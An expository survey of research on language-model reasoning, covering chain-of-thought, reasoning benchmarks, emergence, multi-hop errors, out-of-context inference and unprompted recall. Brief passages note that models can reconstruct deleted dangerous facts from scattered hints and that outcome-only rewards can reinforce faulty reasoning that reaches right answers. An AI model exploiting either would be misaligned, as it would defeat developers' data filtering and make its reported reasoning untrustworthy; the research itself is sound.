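The size threshold was only approximate even in 2022, since writing out the steps tripled the accuracy of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. By 2024 it no longer held at all. Llama 3.1 8B gained 67 points from writing out its steps, while a PaLM model of the same size had lost a little in 2022. The 2022 prompts included worked examples and the 2024 prompts did not, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

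Even much smaller models can learn to solve these problems with the right training. *TinyGSM* (2023) trained small models on similar problems that GPT-3.5 had generated, with solutions written as Python programs. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-2's size, solved 63.1% of the GSM8K test problems. This skill is narrow, because the model was trained on one kind of problem and the computer running its programs did the arithmetic. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so newer general models may have trained on its problems or close imitations.

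### Training models to reason at length

The models of 2022 wrote out their steps because examples in the prompt showed them how. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This method doesn't require people to write solutions for the model to copy.

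Models trained this way on many problems learn to write longer chains of thought, check their results and try another approach when they are stuck. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the change as a shift from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. Checking is valuable because errors compound over many steps. If a model that gets each step right 95% of the time catches and fixes half of its errors, that figure rises to 97.5%, and its success rate over ten steps rises from 60% to 78%.

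Cobbe and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that checking a model's solutions improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They trained a second model, the verifier, to judge solutions, and had it choose the best of 100 attempts at each problem.

The verifier learned from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct, so it sometimes learned to approve faulty reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer has the same weakness. In the 2022 experiments, LaMDA reached a right answer by a wrong method. The problem was to find how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go to eat. LaMDA calculated that 12 swim and 12 eat, then answered 12 without subtracting. The answer happens to be right because the remaining third is also 12.

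### Long tasks and research mathematics

The best models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so measuring further progress requires harder tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a mistake that ruins the task, that risk would have fallen from about 18% to 0.3% per minute.

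The exact values are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so these measurements can't show how far the newest models have advanced beyond that level.

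A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable, since it fails half the tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly software work, in which a model can run programs and see the results. Better planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes can lengthen the horizon even if the model gets no better at recalling obscure facts.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

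The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) has 43, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections can't plausibly account for a rise from 5% to nearly 98%, but each of the 43 problems is worth more than two percentage points. As with the penguins, a correct final answer also doesn't prove that every step was valid.

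### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Chain-of-thought reasoning was a leading example in a dispute over whether language models gain abilities abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On many tests, models had done no better than chance up to a certain size, beyond which scores rose quickly.

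Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of score could create the jump. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they argued that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can rise sharply while the probability that models give to the correct tokens improves smoothly.

A ten-step problem shows how this works:

| Reliability of each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
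| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 70% is progress, but it barely changes the score in the right-hand column. A tester who sees only that column would wrongly conclude that models can't do the task at all until their steps are about 80% reliable, and then learn it quickly.

The same reasoning could explain why written steps hurt small models in 2022. With written steps, two sizes of GPT-3-family model scored 2.4% and 46.9% on GSM8K. If every problem took three steps, the models would have gotten each step right about 29% and 78% of the time. At 29%, a model that writes out three steps may do worse than one that guesses. The score rose about twentyfold between the two sizes, while accuracy per step rose less than threefold.

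All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for solutions that are nearly right. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's incorrect solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with an error such as a miscalculation or a single missing step.

OpenAI used a related idea to predict GPT-4's performance on programming problems before its training was complete. It measured how often smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, solved the problems, and extrapolated the average logarithm of that success rate. If a solution takes ten equally reliable steps, the logarithm of its success rate is ten times the logarithm of the success rate for one step. The forecast was accurate for most groups of problems.

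However, the method can predict success only on problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts. A warning would be most useful for problems that small models never solve.

Scoring also can't explain every irregular trend, because a harsh score can hide steady improvement but can't make it look like a decline. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

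*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found evidence of jumps under smoother scores. It tested models at different points in their training, using two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The paper therefore defines emergence by loss instead of size, so a small model with a low enough loss could have an ability that a larger one lacks.

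Multiplying together the reliability of each written step doesn't explain this result, because the model only has to choose an answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the sensible view that some jumps may be real and others not, depending on the task and how the model learns.

Even where all-or-nothing scoring fully explains a jump, it does not explain why the individual steps became more reliable. The jump can also matter in practice, because a model that usually makes one mistake in a ten-step calculation is of little use to someone who needs the correct result. The model can therefore become useful quite suddenly even though its steps improved gradually.

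### Errors in written multi-hop answers

Writing out the steps does not guarantee that a model connects facts correctly. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) checked the reasoning in 1,080 answers from six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompts included the necessary documents, so the models did not need to recall the facts. For example, to explain why the founder of the fashion line Versus died, a model had to get Gianni Versace's name from one document and the cause of his death from another.

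The researchers compared the hops in each answer with those the question required. The most persistent error was making too many hops. Sometimes a model made all the necessary hops and then continued to irrelevant documents. In other cases it made unnecessary hops before reaching the answer, which more often led to a wrong result.

The researchers also flagged overthinking, which included unnecessary detail and repeated checking of the same fact. On MuSiQue, the hardest of their three datasets, they found it in 37% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 62% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model.

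Yadav and colleagues describe overthinking as a systematic cause of wrong answers, but their evidence is mostly correlational, and hard questions could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Extra facts can also be useful. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, recalling related facts helped models reach an answer stored in their parameters. This would plausibly help less when the prompt already contains the answer.

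Longer chains were especially difficult for small models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs made exactly the right hops on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. If every hop had been as reliable as in the two-hop questions, the last two figures would have been about 39% and 28%, so the later hops, or the longer questions as a whole, must have been harder. The 70-billion-parameter version was much more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well up to three hops, but on 45% of four-hop questions it made irrelevant hops before finishing the necessary ones.

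In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) tried to separate finding facts from combining them. They gave four models invented documents and asked them to work out a hidden string, such as a family member's name followed by that person's birth year. The name and the year appeared in different places. The models could write out their reasoning and had up to 50 guesses.

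The paper reports fact-finding scores for three models, which identified 82–92% of the relevant names, dates and other details. But working alone, Llama 3 8B found the string in only 33% of trials, Mixtral in 40% and Llama 2 13B in 7%. Llama 3 8B's success rate fell from 80% on two-hop problems to zero on four-hop problems.

Steele and Katz conclude that combining the facts is the bottleneck. That is plausible, but the models also had to guess the rule for building the string, so some may have connected the right facts and still failed. Each model also had only 15 trials of this kind, spread over three levels of difficulty. If the trials were split evenly, 80% means four successes out of five.

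Dividing the work among three copies of the model, one to extract facts, one to propose patterns and one to produce guesses, raised Llama 3 8B's success rate from 33% to 80%. The copies were also told which guesses had failed, so the division of labour may not explain the whole gain. The paper reports p < 0.001 for this improvement and p = 0.014 for a smaller one in Mixtral, but those values match a comparison with a simple rule-based program. Using the same test to compare each model with and without the division of labour gives p-values of about 0.03 for Llama 3 8B and 0.7 for Mixtral. Llama 3 8B's gain is therefore probably real, but Mixtral's could easily be due to chance.

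## Inferring what no single training document states

In out-of-context reasoning, a model has to infer a fact that no training document states, such as the year the Tarn Lane bridge opened when the only evidence is two reports of its anniversaries. In the reasoning problems discussed so far, the facts a model needed were stated somewhere.

A model that can infer facts from hints scattered across documents may be able to answer questions about an obscure subject even when nobody has written down the answers. This worries safety researchers, because a developer who deletes a dangerous fact from the training text may leave enough hints for the model to reconstruct it.

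### Identifying a city from distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five cities with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a small new dataset. A typical document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Other documents gave the compass direction from one place to another.

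The distance to Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. The researchers made the task harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away, adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounding the result. Each hidden city had about 5,000 documents, none of which named it or asked which city it was.

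The researchers then asked about the cities with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had worked out. In one test, it had to pick a common food in the city from five options, and the four wrong options came from nearby countries. It gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

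It helped the model that an instruction in every document said the labels were codes for real cities, and that the hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) are all famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A model that favors famous answers would do badly on obscure subjects, where the famous answer is rarely right.

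### Coins, functions and hidden values

Treutlein and colleagues used four other tasks, each with a different kind of hidden fact:

| Task | What a typical document shows | What the model must infer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | One distance or direction | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time | Better |
| Coins | One coin flip | How biased the coin is | Detected the direction of the bias, but not whether a coin was biased at all | Did well on both |
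| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's rule | Stated most of the simple rules | Not tested |
| Unnamed functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline | Better |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value | Better |

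The coin task gives the best idea of how much evidence a model can combine. Some models trained on coins with a 70% bias and others on coins with an 80% bias. When asked which bias their coin had, all the models leaned towards 80%, but those trained on 80% coins leaned further. The researchers could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling such coins apart with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips, so the models had probably combined evidence from more than a hundred documents.

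Success was erratic. GPT-3.5 correctly gave the rule "subtract 1" about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned "add 5", often answering "add 2" or "add 3" instead. In a separate run, it learned "add 883" without trouble. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including chance, but don't know which is right.

As a control, the researchers put the evidence in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. The prompt held up to 200 documents, and the model again had to answer without written steps. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. On the two function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models therefore probably did not answer by recalling many training documents and reasoning over them when asked, since GPT-3.5 could not do so even with documents in the prompt. More likely, they encoded the conclusion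 during training.

The control doesn't show that training is a better way to supply evidence in general. Fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 relevant examples, and a model that could write out its calculations might have done much better from the prompt. Adding more documents to the prompt may not have helped much, though, because going from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. In principle, 200 coin flips would have been enough to distinguish a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 95% accuracy.

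GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the inference questions in all four tasks tested on both models. In the cities task, it also predicted distances more accurately, with an average error of about 180 km instead of 280 km. In the other three tasks, it was better at inferring the hidden facts but no better at predicting the training data, so closer learning of the data can't explain those gains. Model size might explain them, but OpenAI may also have changed the architecture or the fine-tuning method between the two models, and Treutlein and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. Their only comparison within a model family, on the parity task, gave mixed results. Llama 3 8B was better than Llama 3 70B at stating the hidden values, but the larger model was better at using them in some other tasks.

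### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had earlier tested a simpler form of this ability on older models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked how Pangolin would reply to an everyday question. No document contained an example of Pangolin's replies. The test was easier than working out a city from many distances because a single description implies that the reply should be in German.

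Fine-tuning on one description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times, did not work. The largest GPT-3 got at most 6% of replies right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, it reached 17%, so varied wording helped here, as it did for direct recall.

The researchers then added examples of three other chatbots behaving as described, to teach the models that descriptions predict behaviour. On one version of the test prompt, GPT-3's results by size were:

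| GPT-3 model, from smallest to largest | Average over seven chatbots | Chatbot that always recites one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 60% |
| Babbage | 14% | 80% |
| Curie | 29% | 90% |
| Davinci (175 billion parameters) | 37% | 100% |

Much of this comes from the chatbot that gives the same sentence in reply to every question, which requires little more than memory. Without it, the averages are roughly 2% for Ada and 25% for Davinci, so scores still improve with size. Davinci could give international dialling codes and the opposites of adjectives, but on this prompt it never replied in German. LLaMA improved less with size. Its published scores for each chatbot average about 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 13-billion one.

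Given enough training data, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked, so they had stored the facts but could not act on them. They were also worse than larger models at the same tasks when the instructions were in the prompt. Part of the gain from size therefore comes from being better at the tasks, such as finding an opposite, and not from connecting training documents.

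Accuracy fell to 9% at best when the models had to combine information from two documents. In this version, the prompt mentioned only the fictitious company that made the chatbot, and separate documents linked the company to the chatbot's name.

Another experiment comes closer to inference from scattered evidence. In the training text, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unattributed descriptions, which agreed with one source more often than with the other. No document stated which source was more reliable. When one source was right 75% of the time, the largest GPT-3 gave that source's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. Even GPT-3 could therefore infer a general pattern from many documents.

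### Recognising a chatbot from its behaviour

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the task in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: one called Pangolin, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and one called Axolotl that used words beginning with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies seemed to follow one of these patterns, and asked the model for its name.

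GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. The high starting rate makes this result less impressive. GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of words beginning with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of being able to identify any of the three.

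In another experiment, the researchers put both the descriptions and the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds, each on replies with a larger share of words beginning with vowels. A GPT-4o that had first learned the description of Axolotl reached the same share of such words after four rounds as an ordinary GPT-4o did after seven. It also became more likely to call itself Axolotl for a while, but by the sixth round it did so less often than at the start, perhaps because the training had made it forget the descriptions. GPT-4o mini again showed no benefit from learning the description first.

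Imran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o succeeded because it is larger, but a comparison of two models with one clear success out of three chatbots is weak evidence for that. GPT-4o may not have needed much reasoning, since training could have created a direct association between German and the name Pangolin. The researchers note that a model that really reasoned could also identify which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, but they did not test this.

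### Why some inferences fail

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, got almost entirely negative results. They fine-tuned models on the birth years of invented people and on statements that two people were born in the same year. The models learned over 90% of these facts. The researchers then asked Llama 2 13B for conclusions that follow from pairs of them:

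| Given in training | Question | Chance | Facts apart in training | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's birth years | Are they the same age? | 50% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100% |
| One person's birth year, and that another shares it | When was the other born? | 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
| That two people each share a birth year with a third | Are the two the same age? | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

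Four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did no better. The last column shows that the reasoning itself was easy. Ten thousand practice examples of this reasoning raised the three scores only to 56%, 7.5% and 59.5%.

Training Llama 2 to write down the relevant facts first raised its score to 93.5% on comparing two known birth years. The other two scores stayed close to chance, because the model never correctly recalled who shared a birth year with the person in the question. Hu and colleagues connect this failure to the reversal curse.

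These questions resemble the two-hop questions that models also failed in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, since the training text states each fact plainly. Yet models can identify a city from thousands of noisy distances. Model size could be part of the reason, because the largest model Hu and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. But Llama 3 8B failed here and succeeded on the parity task.

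A likelier explanation is that training rewards working out the city but not the birth year. A distance between 2,000 and 20,000 km, rounded to the nearest hundred, has about 180 possible values, so it takes up to 7.5 bits to specify. If a model has worked out that City 50337 is Paris, and knows its geography perfectly, it only has to predict the random error, which is about 2 bits. Identifying the city makes thousands of documents easier to predict, so training pushes the model towards doing so. In the birth-year experiments, working out when someone was born does little to help predict the rest of the training text, and the model can memorise each statement instead.

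None of these papers tests this explanation directly. If it is right, models will often infer facts that help them predict many documents, but rarely facts that help with only a few. For example, knowing the year the Tarn Lane bridge opened would help a model predict only two short anniversary reports, which it could memorise separately instead.

### Tracing an answer back to training documents

Researchers can study out-of-context reasoning by planting invented facts in training data or by estimating which training documents contributed to a model's answer. They estimate these contributions because deleting documents and retraining, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would take far too much compute to repeat for every document.

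Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They approximate how much the log probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more:

influence ≈ aᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the direction in which training on the document moves the model's parameters, and a is the direction that would make the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. The influence is positive if the document makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it too.

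Grosse and colleagues applied this method to language models of different sizes in 2023. They found that the influential documents were related to the prompt more abstractly in larger models, while in smaller ones they more often just shared words with it. Berglund and colleagues cite this as evidence that out-of-context reasoning becomes more sophisticated as models get larger. The evidence is useful because it concerns ordinary pretraining text, but an abstract connection between a document and an answer doesn't prove that the model combined several documents to reach a new conclusion.

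In 2024, Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare which training documents affected a model's answers to factual and reasoning questions. Factual answers depended on different documents for each question, and those documents often contained the answer. Answers to reasoning problems of the same type tended to depend on the same documents, which showed a similar procedure but usually did not contain the answer. A model may therefore need a particular document to recall an obscure fact, but it can learn a procedure such as subtraction from many different documents.

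### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Apart from the work on influence functions, this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where relevant documents are plentiful. *Connecting the Dots* devoted a fifth of its dataset to each hidden city. In pretraining, the two reports of the bridge's anniversaries would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents.

Berglund and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated text by mixing ordinary web pages into their chatbot descriptions. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web pages made up 80% of the data. This shows that the models don't need a dataset devoted to one subject, but one document in five was still relevant, so the test doesn't show what happens when only one in a million is. The experiment also kept all 300 wordings of each description, so the amount of relevant text stayed the same.

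The pretraining method may be another obstacle. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that standard pretraining teaches a model how tokens within a document are related, but is not designed to learn efficiently how different documents are related. They first train a model on the relations between documents, then have it write new documents based on existing ones, and pretrain on the old and new documents together. They report strong results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to a trillion tokens. If relations between documents are hard to learn from ordinary pretraining, changing the training text may be a more direct solution than adding parameters.

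Fine-tuning experiments could also underestimate what models can infer from pretraining, which covers far more subjects in far more styles and may give a model a richer picture of the world to help it make sense of new evidence. Treutlein and colleagues and Berglund and colleagues both say that such experiments could overestimate or underestimate models. Still, the city experiment relied on a clear label and an instruction that explained it, and GPT-3.5 did poorly when the unnamed functions had no label.

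In later fine-tuning experiments, models picked up much broader patterns. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a January 2026 paper, describes several of these experiments by Betley and colleagues. Models trained on insecure code could say that the code they write is insecure. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in other ways as if it were from the nineteenth century. As with the cities, many examples shared one hidden explanation. Models more capable than GPT-4o may need fewer examples, but these experiments do not show whether two scattered documents would be enough.

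## Using relevant knowledge without being asked for it

In the tests described so far, the model is asked for a particular fact or conclusion. To predict whether the council will close the Tarn Lane bridge, a model has to recall the bridge's age even though the question doesn't mention it.

To measure unprompted recall, a tester would list the facts that bear on a question and ask the model for each one separately. The score is the share of the facts it can give that it also brings up when it sees only the original question:

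unprompted recall = (relevant facts it can give and also brings up unasked) / (relevant facts it gives when asked)

A model that can give ten relevant facts and brings up four of them scores 40%. Facts it can't give don't count, so lacking knowledge doesn't lower the score.

### A rope made of jeans

The complaint about GPT-4 in the 2023 exchange came with an example. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten had asked how a person with nothing but blue jeans and a pocket knife could escape from a 40-foot tower. GPT-4 suggested cutting the jeans into strips and making a rope, but it left out several things:

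- The strips should be as wide as possible, so that the rope is less likely to break.
- A shorter rope can have wider strips.
- A 30-foot rope is long enough, because someone hanging by their hands 10 feet up has their feet only 3 or 4 feet above the ground.
- The rope will get longer in use, because denim often stretches and the knots tighten.
- The size of the trouser legs limits how wide the strips can be.

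These points affect one another. With a fixed amount of cloth, and ignoring the cloth used in knots, a 30-foot rope can have strips a third wider than a 40-foot one.

There are six relevant points, counting the idea of cutting strips, and GPT-4 brought up one. Its score would be 1/6, or 17%, if it could have given all six when asked, and 50% if it could have given only two. The commenter didn't report asking about the points separately, so we can't calculate the real score.

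The wording of the follow-up questions would matter too. "Is the rope likely to stretch?" suggests the answer, and a model that tends to agree would get credit for saying yes. "What happens to a denim rope when someone hangs from it?" is a fairer test. But even a fair question can fail to reveal knowledge the model has. According to *Inside-Out* (2025), models sometimes fail to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts even though they reliably rate it above the wrong ones.

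A tester should also count irrelevant points, or a model could score 100% by writing down everything it has stored about denim. The tester should report the number of facts alongside the score, because a model that mentions eight of the twenty relevant facts it can give is more useful than one that mentions one of two, yet it scores 40% rather than 50%. GPT-4 may have left some points out because its post-training favoured short answers, not because it failed to retrieve them.

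### People also need hints

People often fail to use what they remember. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) showed this with a puzzle about a doctor and a tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten thinks of this without help.

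Gick and Holyoak had students memorise three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so he splits his army into small groups that converge along different roads. After a short break, the students tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three did, and two of those gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so memory doesn't explain the difference.

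Dividing the 20% who succeeded without a hint by the 92% who succeeded with one gives about 22%, a rough human counterpart to the score for unprompted recall. In another experiment, the students learned only one story. Of those who read about the general, 43% solved the problem before getting a hint and 76% had solved it by the end, a ratio of 57%.

The groups were small. The students had also read the story only minutes earlier, and people may do worse when the useful memory is years old. Later work found a similar pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) reported that, across the 1980 experiments and a 1983 follow-up, about 30% of people solved the problem without a hint and another 50% solved it with one. In Bauernschmidt's replication, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story. GPT-4's omissions therefore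 don't show that it was worse than a typical person at using relevant knowledge without being asked.

Holyoak later gave the same problem to text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022). Given the problem alone, the model proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When it was given the general's story first, it found the solution of using several weak rays. When the researchers added two unrelated stories, it went back to proposing the injection, but when they told it to consider the earlier stories, it picked out the relevant one and solved the problem.

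GPT-3 failed and succeeded under the same conditions as many of the students. But this was an informal test on only a few problems. The stories were also in the prompt, so GPT-3 had to identify a story as relevant but didn't have to retrieve it from its parameters. Webb and colleagues also found in early tests that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories matched a third. That task includes an instruction to compare the stories, so it doesn't measure unprompted recall either.

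### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The question is a good test of unprompted recall because a model almost certainly knows this.

A model might correctly recommend driving to a car wash because it used the fact that the car must be there, or because it tends to recommend driving for any errand. To tell these apart, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared situations that differ in one fact. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk, so a model that still recommends driving probably wasn't reasoning about the car.

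They wrote 100 such pairs, checked them with human raters, and tested ten models. These are some of the results:

| | Acts on the hidden requirement when it applies | Acts as if it applied when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which most raters agreed. Even so, nine of the ten models were worse than people at telling the two situations apart, mainly because they applied requirements that weren't there.

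Li and colleagues also tested the effect of a cue by stating the requirement in one version of each question and adding an irrelevant clause of similar length in another. Stating the requirement helped Llama 4 Scout by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did. For seven of the ten models the benefit was 7 points or less, so those models were already using most of these everyday facts without a cue.

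The exception was requirements that something be physically present, like the car at the car wash. GPT-5.4 acted on these only 47% of the time. When the errand was to get new tyres fitted to a car at a shop across the street, models recommended driving in 46% of their answers on average. The format also made the task easier than the rope puzzle, because the models had only two options.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with 1,145 requests that can't work, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request surrounds the problem with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, but it recognised the problem and declined to go ahead only 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected requests that models got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday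 use.

They argue that the models had the knowledge and didn't apply it. As evidence, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the distracting context. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. But in those cases the models had already brought up the relevant fact when they pointed out the problem. The researchers didn't ask again about the cases that matter for unprompted recall, in which a model never mentioned the problem. It's also unclear how common these were, because the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7's different kinds of response add up to about 111%.

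Their results do show that bringing up a fact and acting on it are different steps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) separates these steps further. A Llama model correctly identified the mental states of characters in short stories 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this understanding. The stories contained the necessary information, so the model didn't need to recall obscure facts.

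*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean test, keeps the required knowledge the same while making it harder to apply. As the questions became harder, the share of three Korean models' errors that came from failing to apply knowledge rose from 37% to 77%. Giving eight models the relevant knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level, but accuracy at the hardest level still ranged from 63% to 94%. A model that gives poor advice about the bridge may therefore not have recalled the bridge's age, or may have recalled it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

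### Does unprompted recall improve with size?

No published test appears to compare unprompted recall from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Such a comparison would be difficult because GPT-2 could give so few facts when asked that its score would depend on a handful of them. It could even score higher than GPT-4 while giving far less useful answers.

Answers to the car-wash question show little sign of improving steadily with model size. Li and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and six of them preferred walking in every wording of the question. That preference didn't consistently weaken as models got larger. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the errand was to get coffee 10 metres away. Its correct answer therefore seems to come more from a general lean towards driving than from better reasoning about the car.

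A clearer pattern appears in direct recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested 16 models on TriviaQA with and without the first token of the answer as a cue. The Gemma 3 family shows the trend:

| Parameters | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 8.5% | 40.3% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 26.9% | 59.9% | 45% |
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 79.5% | 71% |
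| 12 billion | 75.7% | 88.7% | 85% |
| 27 billion | 83.9% | 93.4% | 90% |

Larger models apparently need less help to produce facts they have stored. But the last column doesn't measure unprompted recall, because the question already asks for the fact. The first token, given as a cue, also reveals part of the answer, and sometimes all of it. The small models may therefore have used the cue to guess some answers they had never stored.

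There is also some evidence that recent versions of the same product have improved. On the requests that can't work, Claude Opus rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. Neither company has published the models' sizes, so the gains may have had nothing to do with size.

### Asking for the facts first

If a model doesn't use all the relevant facts it has learned, one remedy is to have it list them before it answers. *From Storage to Access* (2026) names several such methods. In generated-knowledge prompting, the model writes down relevant facts and then answers with those facts in its context. In RECITE, it first recites relevant passages from memory, and in Step-Back, it first considers a more general question. For the rope, that question might be what makes any improvised rope safe.

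None of these methods gives the model new information, so any improvement suggests that it had stored something useful and wasn't using it. The improvement doesn't measure that unused knowledge precisely, because writing a list also gives the model more computation before it answers. The improvement can also be small. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores by only 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

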